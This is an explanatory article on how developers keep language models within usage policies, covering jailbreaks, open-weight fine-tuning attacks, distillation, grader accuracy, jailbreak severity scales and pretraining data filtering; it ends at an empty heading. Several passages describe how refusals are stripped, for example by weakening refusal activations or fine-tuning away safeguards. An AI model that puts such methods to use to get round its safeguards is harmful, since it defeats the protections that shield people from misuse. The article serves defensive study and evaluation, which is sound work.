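# Keeping language models within their usage policies under jailbreaks and distillation

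## What usage policies, jailbreaks and distillation are

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and computing again. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer these models to the public for almost any task that a person can describe, and some of those tasks would do serious harm. The companies therefore publish usage policies, which are rules on what a model may and may not help with.

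Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids anyone to use the company's models to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, write malware, produce sexual material involving minors or spread disinformation, among many other things. Whether a request breaks the policy sometimes depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, probing a computer system for weaknesses is ordinary security work if the owner has agreed to it and a violation otherwise, but the request may be worded identically in both cases. Automatic safeguards can block an answer while the model is producing it, and a team at the company watches for violations and can warn, restrict or ban users.

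The list includes jailbreaking and unauthorised distillation, which is training another model on a model's outputs without permission. Understanding how either works requires knowing how developers build a model.

### From raw text to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into six stages. A harmless request shows what each stage contributes. In January 2022, OpenAI published two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences."

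To train a language model, developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. This is their first chance to keep the model from learning about a dangerous subject, by leaving out pages that cover it.

Pretraining comes next and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes the collected text in batches, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The product is a base model, which predicts text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model at about this stage, responded to the moon-landing prompt with more prompts, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to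 a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since a prompt like the moon-landing one could well come from a list of exercises.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, began its response to the same prompt with "People went to the moon". Developers also do most refusal training at this stage.

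The last three stages concern the product around the model. In system integration, the developer adds a chat interface, web access and often a filter that reads prompts and answers. The filter should let through a request about the moon landing, and it may stop one about nerve agents even when the model would have answered it. In deployment, the developer opens the system to users through a website or an application programming interface (API). The developer then monitors and updates the system for as long as it runs.

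### Why a model can know what it refuses to say

GPT-3 was presumably pretrained on plenty of text about Apollo before anyone trained it to answer questions about it. Post-training mainly changed which of the many possible continuations was most likely. Training a model to refuse works the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove or substantially change this knowledge afterwards. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may therefore still have the explanation in its parameters.

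An experiment by Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, shows this more directly. They took two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and weakened a pattern that accompanies refusal in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They did not retrain the models or give them new information. A grader model judged the answers to 100 test prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, before and after the change. The share judged unsafe rose from 1% to 94% for Llama and from 4% to 92% for Qwen. An answer judged unsafe may still be wrong or useless to a criminal, so these figures are better evidence of how easily refusal can be removed than of how much the models knew.

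### Jailbreaks, open weights and fine-tuning attacks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its usage policy forbids. Some jailbreaks disguise the request by rewording it, and others split it into smaller steps that look harmless on their own. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden answer.

Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. The distinction matters to developers because a long, dangerous project needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that yields only one answer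 is of limited help.

All of this assumes an attacker who uses the model through its developer's service. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through such a service, which lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because other people already have copies on their machines.

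Anyone who has a model's parameters can also train them further. A fine-tuning attack is further training that restores knowledge or behaviour the developer removed. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the attack slow and expensive. Researchers have also broken the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning services that some developers sell.

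### Distillation in three forms

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Its three main forms differ in where the training text comes from and how much of the teacher's computation the trainer needs access to.

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of an answer, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The teacher assigns probability $q(a \mid x, y_{<t})$ to token $a$ at position $t$, and the student assigns it probability $p(a \mid x, y_{<t})$.

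**Training on the teacher's texts.** The teacher writes an answer $\hat{y}$ to each prompt, and the student trains on these answers as it would on any other text. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}).$$

At each position, the penalty is larger the less probability the student assigned to the token that the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method for machine translation. Ideally they would have matched the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences, but that sum has exponentially many terms, so they used one highly probable translation of each source sentence. For German–English, this translation had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss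 of quality. The method needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can query a closed model can at least attempt it.

**Matching the teacher's probabilities.** A text records which token the teacher chose and nothing about the alternatives. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the alternatives carry much of what a model has learned. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more probable than mistaking it for a carrot, and the ratio is information about what cars are like. The student therefore trains on the teacher's whole distribution. At one position the loss is the cross-entropy

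$$H(q,p) = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The term $H(q)$ is the teacher's uncertainty, which the student cannot affect. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's and is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose the text so far is "The first people to walk on the" and the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.80 to "moon", 0.15 to "lunar" and 0.05 to "surface", while the student assigns 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is about 0.816, of which 0.613 is the teacher's uncertainty and 0.203 is the divergence that training can remove.

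Hinton and colleagues also softened the distributions with a temperature $T$. A network turns its raw scores $z_a$ into probabilities by the formula $\exp(z_a/T)/\sum_b \exp(z_b/T)$, and a higher $T$ raises the small probabilities enough for the student to learn from them. In a test on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its general bias against that answer. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave that answer on images of other digits. So a student can learn something that no example in its training data shows.

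**On-policy distillation.** In both methods above, the student usually trains on text it didn't write. Once deployed, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and an early error can lead to situations its training never covered. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by having the student write text and the teacher score it. Thinking Machines, in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares the older approach to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a novice gets stuck. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade each move the novice makes.

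A round of training goes as follows. The student answers a prompt. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. Where the teacher rates a token higher than the student did, the update makes that token more likely, and where it rates the token lower, less likely. The improved student then writes the next batch. In the form that *DIAL-OPD* (2026) sets out, the loss is

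$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p}$ means an average over prompts and over answers that the student itself writes. The two distributions have changed places inside the divergence. This "reverse" KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it punishes the student for producing what the teacher considers unlikely. The "forward" KL of the previous method punishes the student for missing what the teacher considers likely. In the moon example the reverse divergence is 0.250 against 0.203. A small student that cannot copy everything tends to spread itself thinly under the forward version and to settle on part of the teacher's repertoire under the reverse one. Agarwal and colleagues tried both and found that the better choice depends on the task.

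On-policy distillation appeals largely because it needs less computation. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, who raised a student model's score on a mathematics test to 74.4% with 1,800 hours of processor time, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours. But Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the student has gone wrong, and that penalizing a bad token does not show which token would have been better.

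### Three situations that need different defences

In the simplest case, the user can only send text to the model. The developer runs the model, sees the traffic, and can filter both the prompts and the responses. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer can patch the system, and it can close the accounts of people who keep trying to jailbreak the model.

Someone who holds the weights faces none of this, because they can easily switch off external filters on their own computer and nobody is watching. The same model can be in both positions at once. The developer Z.ai can guard the service it hosts, but its protections vanish when someone runs the weights on their own hardware, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A defence that works here has to be in the parameters and withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as prompts.

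A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's faults along with its skills, even when no attacker is involved. Reading the training data may not reveal those faults. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Filters on users' prompts don't prevent this, so the developer has to examine the teacher, the data and the finished student.

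According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers increasingly combine several safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. This strategy is called defence-in-depth. When a model's weights are open, however, users can run it without the safeguards added after training.

| Stage | Defence | Situation it addresses |
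|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text | User who types; holder of the weights |
| Pretraining | Teach safe behaviour from the start | User who types; possibly holder of the weights |
| Post-training | Train the model to refuse, or train its activations to resist attack | User who types; holder of the weights until fine-tuning undoes it |
| System integration | Screen prompts and answers with classifiers | User who types |
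| Deployment and monitoring | Test for jailbreaks, patch them, close accounts | User who types |
| Distillation | Choose the teacher, base model and data with care; test the student | Developer who trains a student |

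## Writing the policy and choosing measures of compliance

Developers write usage policies for the people who use their models. To train a model, they also need written guidelines for how it should respond, often without information about who is asking or why. Training and testing both use examples, so developers then have to turn these guidelines into requests labelled "answer" or "refuse", and choose measures of how closely the model complies.

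### A policy written for a model

OpenAI's document of this kind is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". An earlier edition had a part called "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI intended to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the edition of 29 October 2026, which rests on five values: OpenAI wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be truthful about what they know and do, help people make their own decisions, and show care for the people their work affects. OpenAI says it made the change because its models now take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions do not address.

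The Spec also ranks the people who give a model instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a developer limits a chemistry tutor to the school syllabus, for example, a pupil can ask for a longer explanation but can't use the tutor to plan a trip, and neither the pupil nor the developer can get its help with a nerve agent.

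In the Spec, minimizing harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. A tester can check the boundaries against a list of forbidden requests. Foreseeable consequences are harder to test because somebody has to judge each case, and a policy's examples matter most for these judgments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that every consideration supports the same answer. If every refused example involves an openly malicious user asking about something dangerous, neither a reader nor a model can learn whether the malice or the danger led to the refusal.

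A published policy is not evidence that models comply with it. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Drawing the line within one subject

In cybersecurity, for example, a workable policy needs a lot of detail because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories it uses for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. The table applies them to five requests a model might receive about an online shop's server.

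| Request | Category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw that a scanner has already reported | Benign use | Allow |
| Look for flaws that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many such requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Look for flaws that no other widely available model can find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Write code that exploits a flaw, to prove to the owner that it is real | High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
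| Write ransomware to lock the shop's files | Prohibited use | Block |

The two requests to look for flaws could have identical wording. They are distinguished by the ability of other models, which changes from month to month, so the right label for a test question can change too. Anthropic blocks the exploit request even from a professional the owner has hired, because it cannot yet reliably tell such users from criminals.

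The prohibited category includes some things that defenders do. Security teams regularly practise evading detection software, but Anthropic prohibits help with it on the grounds that attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. Anthropic treats taking a malicious program apart to understand it as benign, but prohibits debugging one.

Anthropic calls the precaution in the second row a safety margin. The company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This complicates scoring, because a tester who labels those requests "should block" will report fewer false positives for the same system than one who labels them "should answer".

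### What attack success rate leaves out

If testers make $n$ attempts to draw forbidden answers from a model and a grader judges that $s$ of them worked, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{s}{n}.$$

The result depends heavily on which requests and attacks the testers chose. The developer has probably trained the model against well-known jailbreaks, so these will usually succeed less often than an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

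The rate also mixes two weaknesses, since some models answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry consortium, separates the two in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It measures the share of acceptable responses to plainly worded requests, then the share under publicly known jailbreaks, and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. A model that falls from 95% to 70% has a gap of 25 points. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points but behaves worse both with and without the jailbreaks, so the gap is hard to interpret without the starting figure.

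### How graders decide that an attack worked

A large test produces thousands of answers, too many to pay experts to read. Early studies searched the text for refusal phrases and counted an answer as a successful jailbreak if it did not begin with one. Others used classifiers built to detect toxic language. *JADES* (Chu, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) objects that neither method measures whether an answer is harmful, since an answer can begin with "Sure" and contain nothing useful, and a dangerous answer can be polite.

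Most newer graders are language models that follow written instructions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used graders with human judgements of the same answers. They define success differently:

- HarmBench is a model fine-tuned to recognise whether an answer is an instance of a specified harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for a single overall verdict.
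- JailbreakRadar requires an answer to add something of substance, to provide some of what the user requested or show willingness to, and to stay on the subject.
- StrongReject gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of an answer, then judges whether they are complete enough.

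A harmless request shows how JADES works. Suppose someone asks how to bake bread, and the grader assigns weights of 0.3 to the ingredients, 0.4 to preparing the dough and 0.3 to baking. An answer that lists the ingredients fully (1), is vague about the dough (0.25) and omits the baking (0) scores $0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.4$. JADES counts anything above 0.25 as at least a partial success, so this useless recipe would add to the attack success rate. A threshold of 0.75 would exclude it.

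Mu used two sets of answers. On JailbreakQR, which has 400 answers from four older models, JADES agreed with the human labels in 92.3% of cases, StrongReject in 89.5% and HarmBench in 88.3%. The other set, JailMeter-Eva, is harder because it leaves out plain refusals. It has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human annotators judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages for three of the graders imply these counts:

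| Grader | Counted as successes | Of these, wrongly | Real successes missed | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

The attack success rates in the last column are close together only because the errors partly cancel. More than a third of the attacks that JailbreakBench counted as successes were failures according to the annotators. A developer who used its labels to choose which answers to train against would put much of the effort into the wrong ones.

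Grader error matters more as models get safer. Let $s$ now be the true success rate, $r$ the share of real successes that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then

$$\text{reported rate} = rs + f(1-s).$$

For JADES on JailMeter-Eva, $r$ is about 92% and $f$ is 3.9%. At these rates, a model whose true rate was 1% would get a reported rate of about 4.8%, and most of the attacks counted as successes would actually have failed. For a real model, the size of the error depends on how many failed attacks end in plain refusals, which should be easier for the grader to recognise. The sensible remedy is to have people read the answers the grader flags, which is practical when there are few of them.

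The ranking calls for caution. The same team built JADES and JailbreakQR and may have put the same idea of success into both, although JADES also came first on the other team's data. All the answers are in English. Mu also ran the five graders that need a general-purpose language model on the same model, which makes the methods comparable but means that the figures don't describe each grader exactly as its makers released it.

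### From one attempt to many

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The security company Gray Swan tests models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing within one attempt. With 50 independent attempts,

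$$P_{50} = 1-0.986^{50} \approx 0.51,$$

so a rate that sounds low would give a persistent attacker about an even chance.

Independence is doubtful, though, judging by Gray Swan's own competitions, in which members of the public try to jailbreak models for prize money. Gray Swan counts 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others probably gave up early, and some models are much easier to break than others, but it seems clear that skill also varies enormously.

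Suppose one attacker in ten has a 14% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts nearly all the skilled attackers will have succeeded and nobody else will. The overall share is then about 10%, instead of the 51% expected if every attacker had a 1.4% chance. A skilled attacker, however, has a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts.

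People also learn from refusals, which should make their later attempts more likely to work. But the developer may close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. A success rate within $k$ attempts is therefore most useful when testers measure it by letting people or programs make $k$ attempts, instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

A successful jailbreak may yield only one answer, so testers also measure how much money or expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of a reliable jailbreak below $300 for each of two leading models. When testers find nothing, they have only a lower bound, such as "more than 200 hours for this team", and a better team might need less time. These measures also cover only discovery. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no money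 or effort until the developer fixes the system.

### What safety costs the other users

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need a set of requests that the model should answer. The false-positive rate is the share of these that the system refuses, blocks or sends to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores badly on this index, but a buyer can't tell from the score alone whether a mediocre model is too permissive or too strict.

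Very low false-positive rates can still mean many mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, the filter blocks

$$99{,}999 \times 0.0005 \approx 50$$

harmless requests for the one harmful request present. Even if it never misses a harmful request, only about 2% of its blocks are correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.001%. Closing an account after a single block would therefore punish mostly innocent people. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but weaker than they look, because someone whose job involves a sensitive subject will set off the filter again and again.

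The overall share of harmless requests that a filter blocks can mislead, because most people never ask about malware or viruses. A filter that blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests might block a large share of a security engineer's. Testers can show this by reporting a separate rate for harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

A defence can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the policy. Developers usually measure this loss by subtracting the model's benchmark score with the defence from its score without it. An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. A one-point drop on a benchmark that covers 50 equally weighted subjects could be a 50-point drop in one of them, perhaps virology, and no drop in the rest.

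### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Attack success rate treats all forbidden answers alike, but a jailbreak that draws out textbook material hardly compares with one that helps an expert attack a power grid. The issue became urgent in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's tests, exposed nothing beyond the reach of weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) then proposed four criteria for judging severity:

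- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In July, Anthropic followed with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Among Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an attack that common tutorials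 already teach rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

A jailbreak's score for capability gain depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects it.

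An invented case shows how the scores change. A researcher discovers a way of wording requests that gets a model to find serious flaws in many kinds of web software, including some flaws that no other public model can find. The method takes skill and dozens of retries, and the researcher tells only the developer. Later, someone posts an improved version online that works the first time. Later still, free tools can find the same flaws. The example assumes that every criterion is scored from 0 to 4, as capability gain is.

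| Criterion | Reported privately | Improved version online | Free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | CJS-0 |

The total doubles when the improved version appears, although the model finds the same flaws as before. A developer who gave the private report a low priority because it scored only 7 points could suddenly face a much worse problem.

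Another drawback of adding the scores is that a low score on one criterion can offset a high score on another. For example, a jailbreak that exposes a single devastating flaw scores zero for breadth. Anthropic lists this case among those where reviewers may raise the level, along with jailbreaks that the developer cannot fix soon.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria.

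A common scale does not settle who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not promise to act. Capability gain is the measure most open to dispute, because the scorer has to decide which existing tools to compare the jailbroken model with.

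## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a developer may prefer to remove a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned, and neither can disabling the refusals in downloaded weights.

The argument for filtering depends on the filter finding nearly all of the relevant text and on the model having no other way to get the missing knowledge, such as reading it in a prompt, learning it in later training or working it out from related facts. Most of the evidence for and against filtering concerns one of these two assumptions.

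### Building a filter

The developer first has to define which knowledge to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) targeted the biology behind WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. This lets researchers publish and compare results, but a model could score poorly and still have dangerous knowledge that the questions don't cover.

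The next step is a fast keyword screen, because a training set of hundreds of millions of documents is too large to put through a slow classifier. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 91% of the total, without further checks.

A list of words can't distinguish dangerous instructions from safety advice, so the full pipeline sends documents with blocked terms to a stronger classifier. This is a fairly small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It should discard a text that begins "The steps needed to create a pathogen include" and keep a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs. Documents without blocked terms, such as a page about the philosopher Albert Camus, skip the classifier. Because so few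 documents reach it, running it took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The classifier gives each document a probability of being dangerous, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to remove it. A low threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more useful science. Two measures describe this trade-off. Recall $R$ is the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, and precision $P$ is the share of removed documents that really are dangerous. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score,

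$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that a high F1 score doesn't guarantee a good filter. To remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they tested several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest at 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. A model trained on data filtered by the two in sequence answered dangerous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone worked. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial test documents did not resemble real web pages closely enough.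 The only sure way to test a filter is therefore to train a model on what it lets through, which is by far the most expensive step.

Before training, the developer has to replace what the filter removed. Otherwise the filtered model would train on less text and might do worse at everything, which would make the filter look more harmful than it is. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents, so the filtered and unfiltered sets were the same size. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents twice. In one version they also replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

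The developer then pretrains a model from scratch and tests whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge and whether it has lost other abilities. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of missing knowledge because models are good at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On a second set of 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. To check for the loss of other abilities, they used standard tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading, and school and college biology.

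### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were a finishing stage, called annealing, with a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it matched, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the finishing set. Their weak filter used the classifier in the finishing stage and removed only about 5% of documents there.

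The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and they showed no loss on the general tests.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model. This form of post-training scrambles a model's activations when it processes a forbidden subject, and earlier research had found it the hardest post-training safeguard to undo. Neither data filtering nor circuit breakers did better in every case.

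| Test or attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Lowers the score | Lower it further |
| Rating each answer separately | Lowers the score to chance | Lower it less |
| Sixteen solved questions in the prompt | Helps | Help more |
| A prompt prefix found by automated search | Helps more, on average | Help |
| Fine-tuning on text about the subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fail far sooner |
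| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles | Holds | Fail quickly |
| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resist, when added to a filtered model |
| Fine-tuning, then supplying the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fail, even on a filtered model |

The paper is best known for its fine-tuning result. The attackers trained each model on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject over 10,000 steps (parameter updates). In earlier studies, post-training safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The Wikipedia result may matter just as much in practice, because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own harmless data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models any of the missing biology knowledge.

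Filtering failed when attackers put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of one scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use a text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. That seems right for a single paper, but it is less reassuring for an agent that searches the web, reads fifty papers and assembles the results for someone who couldn't have understood them.

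The team also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, hoping this would work better than just leaving them ignorant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the data for the finishing stage. This often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the fake documents taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove a precise technical fact because only a few documents contain it, whereas willingness to insult someone or go along with a bad request needs no special knowledge and can be learned from almost any kind of text. For such behaviour, developers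 may do better to rewrite unsafe text than to delete it, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety Pretraining*.

The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the researchers had not trained them as assistants. All the evidence on dangerous knowledge comes from multiple-choice questions. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim goes beyond the experiment, which showed only that one kind of further training worked slowly.

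### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues reported a much more modest result. Their filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so they measured the change against the part of the score above chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Two thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained after filtering. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so filtering could have only a small measurable effect. The researchers also chose a threshold that caused no significant loss on any test of harmless capabilities. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

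Chen and colleagues provide the most direct public evidence from a leading developer, and they describe a filter that a company could use without degrading its product. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their results don't show how well the filter would hold up against someone who had the weights.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

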